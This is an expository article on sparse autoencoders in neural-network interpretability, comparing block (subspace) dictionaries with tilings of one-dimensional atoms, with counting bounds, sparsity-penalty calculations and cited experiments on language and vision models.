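# One multidimensional block or many one-dimensional atoms: when two sparse descriptions of the same data can be told apart

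## What does it mean to describe the same data by one block or by many atoms?

A neural network computes in layers. At each layer, it produces a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for each position in its input (a word or part of a word in a language model, a patch of the picture in a vision model). In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768. Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks compute, so they want to know what these vectors represent. The individual entries are hard to interpret because a single entry can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore usually rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts from a fixed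 set, hoping that each part represents one property of the input, called a feature.

The values of a continuous feature, such as hue or the time of year, may sweep out a small region of activation space, perhaps part of a plane. We can describe that region as a single object with a couple of internal coordinates, or as many separate directions that each cover a small piece of it. Both descriptions can fit the same activations, so the question is whether anything in the activations, or in how the network uses them, favours one over the other.

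### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is a fixed collection of directions in activation space. Each direction, called an atom, is a unit vector scaled by a single coefficient. The coefficients for one activation form its code, which is sparse when almost all of them are zero. L0 is the number of nonzero coefficients in the code.

Dictionaries usually hold many more atoms than d because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so any larger set must include some that overlap, and a readout along one of these also picks up activity along the others it overlaps with. Sparsity makes this overlap tolerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two independent on/off features share one number, equal to the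 first minus the second. If only one feature is on, the sign shows which; the two are confused only when both are on and the number is zero. When each feature is on 1% of the time, a decoder that reads the positive and negative parts separately accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout accounts for no more than half.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into coefficients:

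f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder adds up the atoms v₁, v₂, …, each scaled by its coefficient, and puts the offset back:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following sum small, averaged over the sample:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients and drives most of them to zero. Many later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest coefficients. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with this penalty on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms.

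A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, consisting of an atom and the encoder that sets its coefficient. Many papers call it a feature. Shi and colleagues avoid that word because it assumes the latent matches something the network represents, which is what one hopes to find out.

### Two models of where activations come from

Every dictionary carries an assumption about how the activations arose. For a standard sparse autoencoder the assumption is a sparse sum of scaled directions:

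x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The a's are single numbers, nearly all zero for any one input, and the directions v are close to perpendicular. The rival is a sparse sum of points from low-dimensional subspaces:

x = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + …

Each V is now a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, and each z is a list of k coordinates. Again, only a few of the z's are nonzero for a given input. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, present the two descriptions as the one-dimensional and multi-dimensional superposition hypotheses. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a version of the multi-dimensional hypothesis that adds noise, lets at most s features be active at once, and bounds the overlap between any two subspaces.

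A block is a group of k atoms that spans one of these subspaces. Its atoms switch on and off together, and when they are on, their coefficients can take any values, including negative ones. Block sparsity means counting or penalising active blocks, not the individual coordinates inside them. The idea comes from older work in statistics and signal processing. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) justifies it by distinguishing whether a feature is present in an activation from where it lies within its range, and argues that only presence should be rare. In a block, the length of the coordinate list z measures presence, and its direction gives the position.

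Setting k = 1 in every block turns the block formula into the atom formula. Conversely, multiplying out each Vz column by column gives a sum of scaled single directions, which is why Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis a stricter version of the old one. The block model also specifies which coefficients belong together, but this grouping can't be read from an individual activation, which is only a list of d numbers.

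A block is a flat subspace, but a feature's values often lie on a curve or curved surface within it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore write an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces that each lie in a low-dimensional subspace. A single scaled direction is the special case where the manifold is a ray, a half-line starting at the origin.

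The subspace dimension of a feature is the number of linear directions it spans, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters needed to locate a point on it. The two can easily differ. One angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle spans a plane, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 and its subspace dimension is 2. For the surface of a sphere the numbers are 2 and 3, and for a helix they are 1 and 3. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark positions in a text form a helix, which looks like a circle from below. The difference can be large, because a closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ has a single parameter but spans four dimensions, and each further harmonic adds two more. Fel and colleagues found a curve of this type in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where the parameter is the orientation of a curved line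 in the picture. The size k of a block has to match the subspace dimension, so a feature with one parameter may need a big block.

### One circle, written twice

Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 in a plane of a 768-dimensional activation space. If u and w are perpendicular unit vectors in that plane, the feature contributes cos θ · u + sin θ · w to the activation when its value is the angle θ. The angle could represent the day of the week or the month of the year. Engels and colleagues found both arranged in circles in GPT-2 small, though researchers still dispute how to interpret such circles.

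As a block, the feature has k = 2 and coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which are 0.87 and 0.5 at θ = 30°. The same two atoms are active for every θ, and only their coefficients change.

A ring of atoms describes the feature with N unit vectors spaced evenly around the circle. With N = 8, neighbours are 45° apart. A point at 30° lies between the atoms at 0° and 45° and is exactly a weighted sum of the two, with coefficients of about 0.37 and 0.71. A point at 100° uses the atoms at 90° and 135° instead. All the coefficients are positive, which suits a ReLU latent because it can add its atom but not subtract it. The description can also use only one atom per point, with an error that shrinks as N grows.

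Tiling means covering a subspace, or a curved set inside it, with many atoms that each represent a small region. In a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents tiled a circle. Their atoms spread out around it, and each latent fired on its own arc.

With two active atoms, the ring and the block both reproduce every point exactly, using two numbers per point. They differ in whether every point uses the same pair of atoms. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) notes that a multidimensional feature is like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, with one ray for each point and no ray having special status. The ring is a finite sample from that collection.

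Real dictionaries may not match either extreme exactly, and Bhalla and colleagues name three cases. In capture, one small fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point of the feature to within a stated error. In shattering, nearly disjoint atoms cover separate regions of the feature, as in the ring. In dilution, many overlapping atoms together reconstruct the feature, and no small group is enough.

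Tiling is one possible explanation for what Bricken and colleagues had earlier named feature splitting, in which several finer latents replace one when a sparse autoencoder is wider. Their example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one firing mostly on letters, another mostly on digits and the last on strings that encode ordinary text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They conjectured that the network holds a cluster of distinct features in similar directions, which a wider dictionary separates. But a wider dictionary could also lay more tiles on one continuous subspace, and the list of latents would grow in much the same way. Dalili and Mahdavi also use the term in a geometric sense, where a feature splits at a budget of s active atoms if s atoms in total cannot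 approximate all its values within the tolerance. The circle splits at a budget of one but does not have to at a budget of two.

### What the data may leave open

A property of a description is identifiable when the data, together with a stated criterion for choosing among descriptions, permit only one answer. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this. As Shi and colleagues stress, one can read off feature values correctly while the directions that generated the data remain undetermined. With blocks and atoms, three things are in doubt:

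- Block or tiling: whether the plane in the example holds one feature with two coordinates or a ring of N features with one coefficient each.
- The size of a block. The circle fits into a block of two, and equally into a block of three or sixteen with the spare coordinates idle. Reconstruction alone favours large blocks, as Fel and colleagues note.
- The partition of directions into blocks. Two circles that often occur together span four dimensions, which a dictionary might hold as two blocks of two or as one block of four. Nor does training with blocks settle the matter: in the experiments of *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), some features came apart, almost always across exactly two blocks.

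The basis inside a block is unique only up to rotation. This ambiguity is different from the choice between one block and many atoms, because rotating the axes and adjusting the coordinates to match changes neither the subspace nor the point described.

Several criteria might help us choose between the two descriptions. Reconstruction error and sparsity penalties are the obvious candidates because training already uses them. Another is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the dictionary, the codes and the residual to within a stated tolerance. We can also examine how the data are distributed within the subspace or how later layers use them.

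### Why the choice matters to someone reading a network

The choice of description affects how many features we count. Dalili and Mahdavi compared a standard sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of blocks on the names of the months in Mistral-7B, a language model. Twelve latents made the dominant contributions in the autoencoder, compared with two blocks in the dictionary. One of those blocks alone held all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Someone who equates latents with features would therefore report twelve features where the block dictionary suggests one or two. The discrepancy could in principle be far larger. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million latents on data where devoting more latents to a single very common feature kept lowering the loss, and it discovered only 3 million features. They leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way.

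The meaning of a single latent changes too. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of temperature in a language model. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of a curve, and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other end. Both labels are accurate but incomplete, because a reader who has only the labels sees two topics and misses that they are positions on one scale. The atoms can also differ between training runs, since a ring of eight atoms rotated by ten degrees covers the circle just as well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom accounts for some of the instability that researchers have observed in learned dictionaries.

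The two descriptions differ most clearly under intervention. Researchers often test a latent by raising its coefficient and watching how the output changes. In the ring of eight, at θ = 30°, doubling the coefficient of the 45° atom moves the angle only to about 36°, while the vector grows 69% longer and leaves the circle. To reach 60°, researchers would have to switch off the 0° atom, switch on the 90° atom, and set the coefficients of the 45° and 90° atoms correctly. In the block, rotating the two coordinates reaches any angle and keeps the length at 1. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a reason why steering a model through single latents so often works badly.

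That argument assumes that the network uses the angles in between, which it may not do for the days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring, and that weekday names in natural text do not fall on the arcs between those states.

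## How many atoms does it take to replace one block?

The number of atoms needed depends mostly on how many may be active at once. Suppose a feature fills a subspace of dimension k, and a block describes each point in it with k coordinates. A dictionary places N atoms in the subspace and uses at most s of them for any one point. If s equals k, very few atoms are enough to match the block exactly. If s is smaller than k, the atoms can only approximate the block, and N grows as the allowed error shrinks, sometimes becoming extremely large.

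### With k active atoms the match is exact

Atoms in a k-dimensional subspace are in general position when every k of them are linearly independent, meaning that none of the k is a weighted sum of the others. Any k of the N atoms then form a basis, so we can encode a point in the subspace exactly by picking k atoms and solving k linear equations for their coefficients. This takes as many coefficients as the block does, plus extra bits to record which atoms we used.

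General position is easy to achieve. *Democratic Representations* (2014), which calls it the full-spark property, notes that atoms with independent, continuously distributed random entries are in general position with probability one. *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, by Akçakaya and Tarokh, constructs a family of complex-valued atoms that are in general position for any N.

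Each point therefore has many exact codes. In the earlier ring of eight atoms, 24 of the 28 pairs reproduce the point at 30° exactly. The other four cannot, because they pair opposite atoms, which lie on the same line. Akçakaya and Tarokh show that a point has at most one code with k/2 or fewer atoms. The difference between two such codes would be a combination of at most k atoms that sums to zero, which is impossible for atoms in general position. But almost no point in the subspace has a code that short.

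If the subspace contains exactly k atoms, there is only one group to use. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder then captures the feature, provided that the reconstruction error is small and any two atoms in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, this limit is 1/3. Adding a third atom to the plane exceeds this limit, because among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two are within 60° and so overlap by at least 1/2. The guarantee therefore applies only when the subspace has no spare atoms. They point out that an autoencoder with spare atoms there can use different atoms for different regions of the feature.

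ReLU latents add a restriction because their coefficients can't be negative. If all the atoms lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, no non-negative sum of them can reach the other side. The atoms can reach the whole subspace only if, for every direction in it, at least one atom points partly that way. This takes at least k + 1 atoms, such as three in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°.

Even so, no point needs more than k atoms at once, by Carathéodory's theorem for cones. If a non-negative sum uses more than k atoms, those atoms are linearly dependent, so we can shift weight among them without moving the point until one coefficient reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most k active atoms. In the ring of eight, only six pairs can now reproduce the point at 30°, down from 24 pairs. The active atoms must also change with the point. With atoms at 0°, 120° and 240°, a point at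 30° uses the first two and a point at 150° uses the last two. So a ReLU autoencoder can't capture a circle around the origin with a fixed group of two atoms, even though the circle spans only two dimensions. It needs a third atom, or an offset that moves the circle to one side.

### One active atom on a circle

If each point can now use only one active atom, with a coefficient of either sign, each atom covers a line through the origin. If N lines are evenly spaced in the plane, neighbouring lines are π/N apart, so every point on the circle is within an angle of π/(2N) of the nearest line. The best coefficient projects the point onto that line. If the angle between the point and the line is φ, the size of the error is sin φ times the point's distance from the origin.

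The worst relative error is therefore sin(π/2N). Averaging sin²φ over all angles from −π/2N to π/2N gives the mean squared relative error:

1/2 − (N/2π) sin(π/N)

With twelve atoms these come to 0.131 and 0.0057.

An atom with a non-negative coefficient covers only a half-line, so it takes twelve of them to match six signed atoms. With N such atoms, the worst error is sin(π/N) and the mean squared error is 1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N). For N = 12, these are 0.259 and 0.0225.

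A dictionary can have a low mean squared error and still fit some points badly. Twelve non-negative atoms account for nearly 98% of the circle's variance, yet some points are off by a quarter of their length. For large N, the worst error falls as 1/N and the mean squared error as 1/N². Reducing the worst error to 1% takes 158 signed atoms or 315 non-negative ones. If two atoms can be active at once, two signed atoms or three non-negative ones reproduce the circle exactly.

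### One active atom in more dimensions

The directions in a k-dimensional subspace form a sphere whose surface has k − 1 dimensions. Let t be the length of the feature's vector and ε the error we can tolerate. One atom can then cover all directions within an angle β of its own, where sin β = ε/t. These directions form a cap on the sphere, and when β is small, the cap's share of the surface is proportional to β^(k−1). The number of atoms needed to cover the whole sphere therefore grows as (t/ε)^(k−1).

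Caps that cover a sphere have to overlap, so their shares add up to more than 1. *Covering compact metric spaces greedily* (2017) defines this total as the covering density. For a sphere whose surface has n dimensions, *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) gives an upper bound of n ln n + n ln ln n + 5n for the density of the best covering, whatever the size of the caps. For k = 6, where n = 5, the bound is about 35. Overlap can therefore raise the number of atoms by a constant factor, but it does not change the exponent.

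The exponent is k − 1 rather than k because variation in length requires no extra atoms. Scaling an atom covers a whole line through the origin, so points in the same direction share an atom and differ only in its coefficient. As Akçakaya and Tarokh note, multiplying a vector by α multiplies its squared error by α² and doesn't change how many atoms it needs. At a given relative tolerance, a filled disc therefore needs no more atoms than its rim. If the tolerance is absolute, the longest vectors determine N.

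### Between one active atom and k

Dalili and Mahdavi derive a bound for every s below k. They consider the smallest N for which every value of the feature with length t lies within ε of the span of some s atoms, and prove that

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((k−s)/s)

The constant C depends on k, s and how much of the sphere the feature fills, but not on ε.

To prove the bound, we can assume that all the atoms lie in the feature's subspace, because projecting their span onto the subspace never moves it further from a point there. From N atoms we can form at most sN^s groups of s or fewer, and each group spans at most s dimensions. The directions within ε of one span form a band around the sphere. For example, a plane in three-dimensional space gives a thin belt around a great circle. The band is thin in k − s directions, so its area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(k−s). The bands must cover every direction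 the feature takes, so sN^s times the area of one band must be at least the area of that region. Solving for N gives the bound. For a full circle with one active atom, the constant is about 1, so the bound is about t/ε, while the exact count is about 1.57 t/ε.

The counting argument is older than sparse autoencoders. Akçakaya and Tarokh used it to bound the average error for complex vectors, and *An inequality for the entropy numbers and its application* (2013) applies it to general sets of functions. Jeong and Kim give a version for real vectors in *Sparse Linear Representation* (2009) and credit it to Fletcher and colleagues. This version has the same exponent, so typical points require many atoms too, not only a few points that are hard to approximate.

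Jeong and Kim also show that the bound is tight as k grows large, provided N grows exponentially with k. Their construction picks the best single atom, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the best atom for what remains. If one atom always gets within 30% of any vector in the subspace, two get within 9% and three within 2.7%, which is why each extra active atom greatly reduces the total number of atoms needed.

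The table gives the number of atoms, N, that the counting argument requires for a feature that fills its whole sphere, with coefficients of either sign. The span of each group of s atoms comes within the tolerance of some share of the sphere, and N is the smallest number of atoms that gives enough groups to cover the whole sphere.

| Subspace dimension k | Active atoms s | Error up to 30% | Error up to 10% | Error up to 1% |
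|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 160 |
| 3 | 1 | 22 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,200 | 290,000 | 29 billion |
| 6 | 2 | 17 | 140 | 14,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 150 |
| any | k | k | k | k |

These counts are orders of magnitude. Except in the first and last rows, they are lower bounds that ignore overlap, and for k = 6 with one active atom the true number could be up to 70 times larger. Requiring non-negative coefficients at most doubles the number of atoms needed, since we can add the opposite of every atom.

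With one active atom, representing a six-dimensional feature at 10% error would take more than 131,072 atoms, the number in the largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained to represent the whole layer. With three active atoms, it might take only a few dozen.

Dalili and Mahdavi describe the change at s = k as a phase transition. A basis reproduces every point exactly with k active atoms, but no finite dictionary can do so with fewer. How much this matters depends on k and on the tolerance. For a circle, going from one active atom to two reduces the number of atoms needed for 1% error from 158 to 2. For k = 6 with five active atoms, the exponent is only 1/5, so halving the error requires only about 15% more atoms. In that case, five active atoms are nearly as good as six at any ordinary tolerance.

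### Features that fill only part of their subspace

The bound assumes what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. This means that, for at least one direction, the feature takes every value on the sphere of radius t within some fixed angle of that direction. The feature need not take any values elsewhere on the sphere, but within that patch it must vary in all k − 1 directions. A circle in a plane satisfies this, and so does an arc of a circle.

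Many of the curved features that researchers report don't fill a patch of the sphere in their subspace. The earlier curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, for example, lies in four dimensions but has only one parameter. When its points are scaled to unit length, the curve is about 9.9 long. At 10% error one atom covers a stretch of about 0.2, so around 50 atoms are enough with one active at a time. A feature filling the whole sphere in four dimensions would need at least 2,300. For a smooth curve, the number of atoms N grows only as 1/ε, whatever the dimension of the subspace, and more slowly if neighbouring atoms can be active together.

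Discrete features need even fewer atoms. If the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B amounts to seven states, as the experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest, seven atoms reproduce those states exactly with one active at a time. So with one active atom, the feature's intrinsic dimension determines how fast N grows. The large numbers in the table apply only to features that vary in every direction of their subspace.

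### Noise, other features and a shared budget

Real activations contain noise and several features at once. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to this case by enlarging the tolerance. Suppose m features are active, each with length at most t, any two subspaces overlap by at most μ, and the noise has length at most η. Noise and overlap can move the apparent position of a feature within its subspace by at most η + μmt, so the bound holds with ε + η + μmt in place of ε. With five active features and an overlap of 0.02, interference alone adds 10% of t, which raises a tolerance of 10% of t to 20%. The extension also requires μ(2m − 1) < 1, and the enlarged tolerance must be small compared with the patch the feature fills.

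A more serious limitation is that s counts all the active atoms in an activation. The GPT-2 autoencoders in the same paper have 30 to 240 active latents per activation. Even at 30, the extended bound applies only to features with more than 30 dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a circle. Extending the argument to small features requires assuming that the sparsity limit leaves each of them fewer than k atoms. But if 20 features share 60 active latents equally, each gets three, which is enough for any plane.

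Dalili and Mahdavi used synthetic data to test a case where the budget does run short. They built each data point by adding four features drawn from a set of 256, each with a known subspace of up to 16 dimensions, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents that kept only the largest coefficients. For each feature, they counted the atoms that made up 90% of the squared contributions within its subspace. With 64 active latents, the count was 8.1 for four-dimensional features and 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones. Both are close to twice the feature's dimension, which is the number of atoms a basis needs if each axis has one atom for positive values and another for negative.

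With 32 active latents, an average of eight per feature, the atom count stayed at 8.0 for four-dimensional features but rose to 646.8 for 16-dimensional ones. The share of variance explained within the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. The higher count fits the prediction that problems start when a feature gets fewer than k atoms. But hundreds of atoms left more than half the variance unexplained, so they failed to tile the subspaces.

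Their test on a real model is weaker evidence. They took the part of GPT-2's activations that an autoencoder used for times and dates, estimated its dimension as 10, and approximated each example by the best single atom out of N. The largest relative error fell slowly as N grew. In theory, it can fall no faster than N^(−1/9), so halving the error takes at least 512 times as many atoms. But they fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the data, so only the slope tests the theory, and badly placed atoms would also produce a slow decline.

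### From the number needed to the number trained

The count is the smallest number of atoms that can replace the block under a given budget. As Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge, it doesn't determine which dictionary training will select. If k or more atoms may be active, a basis is enough, but training may still add other atoms, and they show separately that doing so lowers the ℓ1 penalty.

If there are too few atoms, training may also leave some features without enough to reconstruct them well. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder divides a fixed number of atoms among features to minimise the total error, with each feature's error weighted by how often the feature occurs. A rare six-dimensional feature might then get only a handful of atoms and be reconstructed poorly, while a common circle could get hundreds because each new atom still reduces its error a little.

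## Can reconstruction error or a sparsity penalty tell the two apart?

Reconstruction error cannot distinguish a block from a tiling, because both can fit the same data exactly. The usual sparsity penalties favour the tiling even when the data come from a block, because every active coefficient adds to the penalty and an unused atom adds nothing. Finding many atoms in one subspace is therefore weak evidence about whether the network holds one feature there or many.

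### Reconstruction error

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of blocks on activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta with d = 768. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. They trained each of three dictionary designs with 96 combinations of these settings. In every design, the share of variance explained on held-out activations rose with all three quantities. A block size of 1 gives an ordinary dictionary of single atoms, so this result seems to favor blocks.

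Larger blocks were almost certain to reconstruct better in this setup, because the number of blocks stays the same as they grow, so the dictionary gains atoms and active coefficients. With 8,192 blocks and 16 active, going from k = 1 to k = 8 raises the number of atoms from 8,192 to 65,536 and the number of active coefficients from 16 to 128. A block of eight can also reproduce anything a block of one can, by leaving seven coordinates at zero. Fel and colleagues expected the result for this reason and concluded that reconstruction alone can't rank the dictionaries. The advantage of blocks was largest in narrow dictionaries and shrank in wider ones. They suggest this is because a wider dictionary can already cover a feature with several small blocks.

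If we instead hold the number of atoms and active coefficients fixed, the order reverses. A block code is then an atom code with an extra rule about which atoms must be active together. Dropping that rule can't make the best achievable fit worse, as long as coefficients may take either sign. Dalili and Mahdavi made a comparison of this kind on GPT-2. Their block dictionary had 4,096 blocks of six atoms, with 20 blocks active, and the standard autoencoders also had 24,576 atoms, with about 120 active. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%. The blocks scored 98.7%, and the three standard designs scored 99.6% or 99.7%.

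Blocks fit better than atoms for a given number of units, but worse for a given number of coefficients. Both results follow from which kind of dictionary is a special case of the other, so we should expect them whatever the activations contain.

### Counting active coefficients

If the code must be exact, L0 is the same for a block and a ring at s = k for almost every point, even though it counts the nonzero coefficients in a code and reconstruction error does not. Almost every point on a circle needs two coefficients in either one, and almost every point in k dimensions needs k.

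The tie breaks once we allow some error. Suppose a point's loss is its squared error plus a penalty p for each nonzero coefficient, with p set to 1% of the feature's squared length. Two perpendicular atoms then give an average loss of 1.92% of the squared length, because most points use both atoms and only those near an axis lower their loss by dropping one. A ring of 24 non-negative atoms gives 1.49%, because about three quarters of the points are so close to an atom that adding a second would reduce the squared error by less than p. With more atoms, the ring's average loss approaches 1%.

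Lowering the penalty p doesn't change the outcome. For any p above zero, a fine enough tiling has a total loss of about p per point. When p is small, a basis has a loss of nearly 2p per point in a plane and nearly kp in k dimensions. Many autoencoders have no explicit penalty because they keep a fixed number of coefficients. But a coefficient that one feature uses is unavailable to the others, so its effective penalty is the error it would have removed elsewhere.

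Fel and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a shorter argument. A faithful code for a k-dimensional feature uses k coefficients, while a single atom can approximate a small region of the feature with one. As the limit on the number of coefficients tightens, the best code therefore covers the feature with many atoms, one per region. They think this explains why sparse autoencoders assign separate atoms to different orientations of a curve in InceptionV1.

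Counting active blocks instead reverses the preference, because a block then reproduces every point exactly with a penalty of p, which no finite ring can match. So we decide which description is preferred when we choose what to count, before we look at any data.

### The ℓ1 penalty on a circle

The ℓ1 penalty can separate exact codes that L0 treats as equal, because it depends on the size of the coefficients. For a circle of radius 1 we can calculate the difference. Place N atoms evenly around it, with non-negative coefficients, and let α = 2π/N be the angle between neighbours. A point at an angle φ beyond one atom has these coefficients on that atom and the next:

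sin(α − φ)/sin α and sin φ/sin α

Their sum simplifies to

cos(φ − α/2)/cos(α/2)

This equals 1 when the point lies on an atom and reaches its maximum, 1/cos(π/N), halfway between two atoms. Averaging over the gap gives a mean cost of

(N/π) tan(π/N)

| Number of atoms N | Mean ℓ1 cost | Highest ℓ1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 |
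| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The rings of 4, 8 and 24 atoms match the sizes that Michaud and colleagues trained in their toy experiment. Two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of either sign have the same average sparsity penalty as four atoms with non-negative coefficients, 1.273. Replacing either set with a ring of eight lowers the penalty by 17% without loss of accuracy.

Eight atoms achieve 80% of the largest possible reduction in the ℓ1 penalty, and going from 24 atoms to a million would lower the penalty by less than 1%. The penalty therefore favors tiling a plane with a moderate number of atoms but gives almost no reason to divide it into hundreds of pieces.

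### Infinitely many atoms are equivalent to a block

The limit of 1 in the table is the point's Euclidean length. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so when unit-length atoms reconstruct a point, the absolute values of their coefficients must add up to at least the point's length. If there is an atom in every direction, a single atom achieves this minimum.

Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010) define the atomic norm for both finite and infinite dictionaries in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*. The atomic norm of a point is the smallest sum of non-negative coefficients that builds it from a given set of atoms. Geometrically, it is the factor by which we must scale the atoms' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, for its edge to reach the point. For eight evenly spaced atoms on the unit circle, the hull is an octagon.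 Points on the circle between its corners lie slightly outside it, so their atomic norm is slightly more than 1. As we add atoms, the polygon fills the disc, and the atomic norm approaches the distance from the origin.

*Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging* (Rao, Recht and Nowak, 2012) treats every unit vector in each of several subspaces as an atom. The atomic norm is then the smallest total length of block contributions that sum to the data, where a block with coordinates z₁, …, z_k has length √(z₁² + … + z_k²). Statisticians call this total length the group lasso penalty when the blocks don't overlap. Penalising blocks by their length is therefore the same as applying the ℓ1 penalty to infinitely many atoms, which are all the unit vectors in the subspaces.

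In this limit, the block and the tiling have the same loss at every point, so neither can have a lower total loss on any dataset. The ℓ1 penalty puts a block at a disadvantage only when it applies to each of the block's coordinates separately.

As atoms are added to a finite ring, the ℓ1 penalty approaches that of a continuous ring, but the number of active atoms does not. *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (2019), a review of methods for locating point sources more finely than an instrument resolves them, notes that the ℓ1 penalty on a grid of possible positions approaches the atomic norm as the grid gets finer. It also notes that a source between two grid positions still has no exact match, and the recovered code may contain many spurious sources. Similarly, a point between two atoms of a ring needs both of them for an exact code, however close together they are.

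In higher dimensions, a tiling can reduce the ℓ1 penalty by more, but it needs more atoms to do so. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the mean ℓ1 penalty on its coordinates in a perpendicular basis is 1.27 for k = 2, 1.5 for k = 3 and 2.04 for k = 6. It grows roughly as √k, while the limit for a tiling stays at 1. To keep the tiling's penalty within 10% of this limit everywhere, every direction must lie within about 25° of an atom. With non-negative coefficients, this takes 8 atoms in a plane, at least 22 in three dimensions and at least 440 in six.

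### Why adding an atom lowers the ℓ1 loss

The calculation so far assumes that codes reconstruct the data exactly, but training trades reconstruction error against the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the preference for extra atoms remains under this tradeoff. They consider a feature spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a k-dimensional subspace, and a dictionary that contains an orthogonal basis v₁, …, v_k of that subspace. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the code. Each point gets the code that minimizes this loss, and coefficients may be positive or negative.

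Because the basis vectors are perpendicular, we can choose each coefficient separately. The best choice moves the coordinate towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than λ. Moving it further would increase the squared error more than it reduces the penalty. This shrinkage leaves a residual even when the dictionary could fit the feature exactly. When every coordinate is larger than λ in absolute value, the residual's coordinate along each basis vector is λ or −λ, with the same sign as the point's own coordinate.

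Now add any other unit vector in the subspace, with coordinates c₁, …, c_k. Its coefficient should stay at zero only if its inner product with the residual is at most λ in size. For points whose coordinates have the same signs as the c's, this inner product is

λ(|c₁| + … + |c_k|) = λ‖c‖₁

A unit vector has ‖c‖₁ > 1 unless it lies along one of the basis vectors. The inner product therefore exceeds λ, and a small positive coefficient on the new atom removes more error than it adds in penalty. The best coefficient, if the others don't change, is λ(‖c‖₁ − 1), which lowers the loss by (λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)². Other points can ignore the new atom. Averaged over the whole feature, the loss falls by at least

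(λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)² P

where P is the probability that a point's coordinates all exceed λ in size and have the required signs.

This guaranteed gain is very small. For example, if λ = 0.1t in a plane and the added atom is at 45° to the two basis vectors, then ‖c‖₁ = √2 and P is about 0.22. The bound is then 0.00019t², or 0.16% of the basis's average loss of 0.118t².

The actual gain is much larger than the guaranteed one because the proof keeps the old coefficients fixed. For a point at 45°, the basis has a loss of 0.131t², and adding the new atom without changing the old coefficients lowers this only to about 0.130t². Using the new atom alone lowers it to 0.095t². With the best coefficients for each point, the new atom lowers the average loss over the circle by 7.6%, nearly 50 times the guaranteed amount.

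An extra atom cannot raise this loss, since its coefficient can be zero, so comparing k atoms with k + 1 may favour the larger dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a result for a fixed number of atoms. They start from a basis plus spare copies of its vectors and rotate one copy slightly towards the direction midway between the basis vectors. Any such rotation, however small, lowers the loss, so the basis with its copies isn't even a local minimum.

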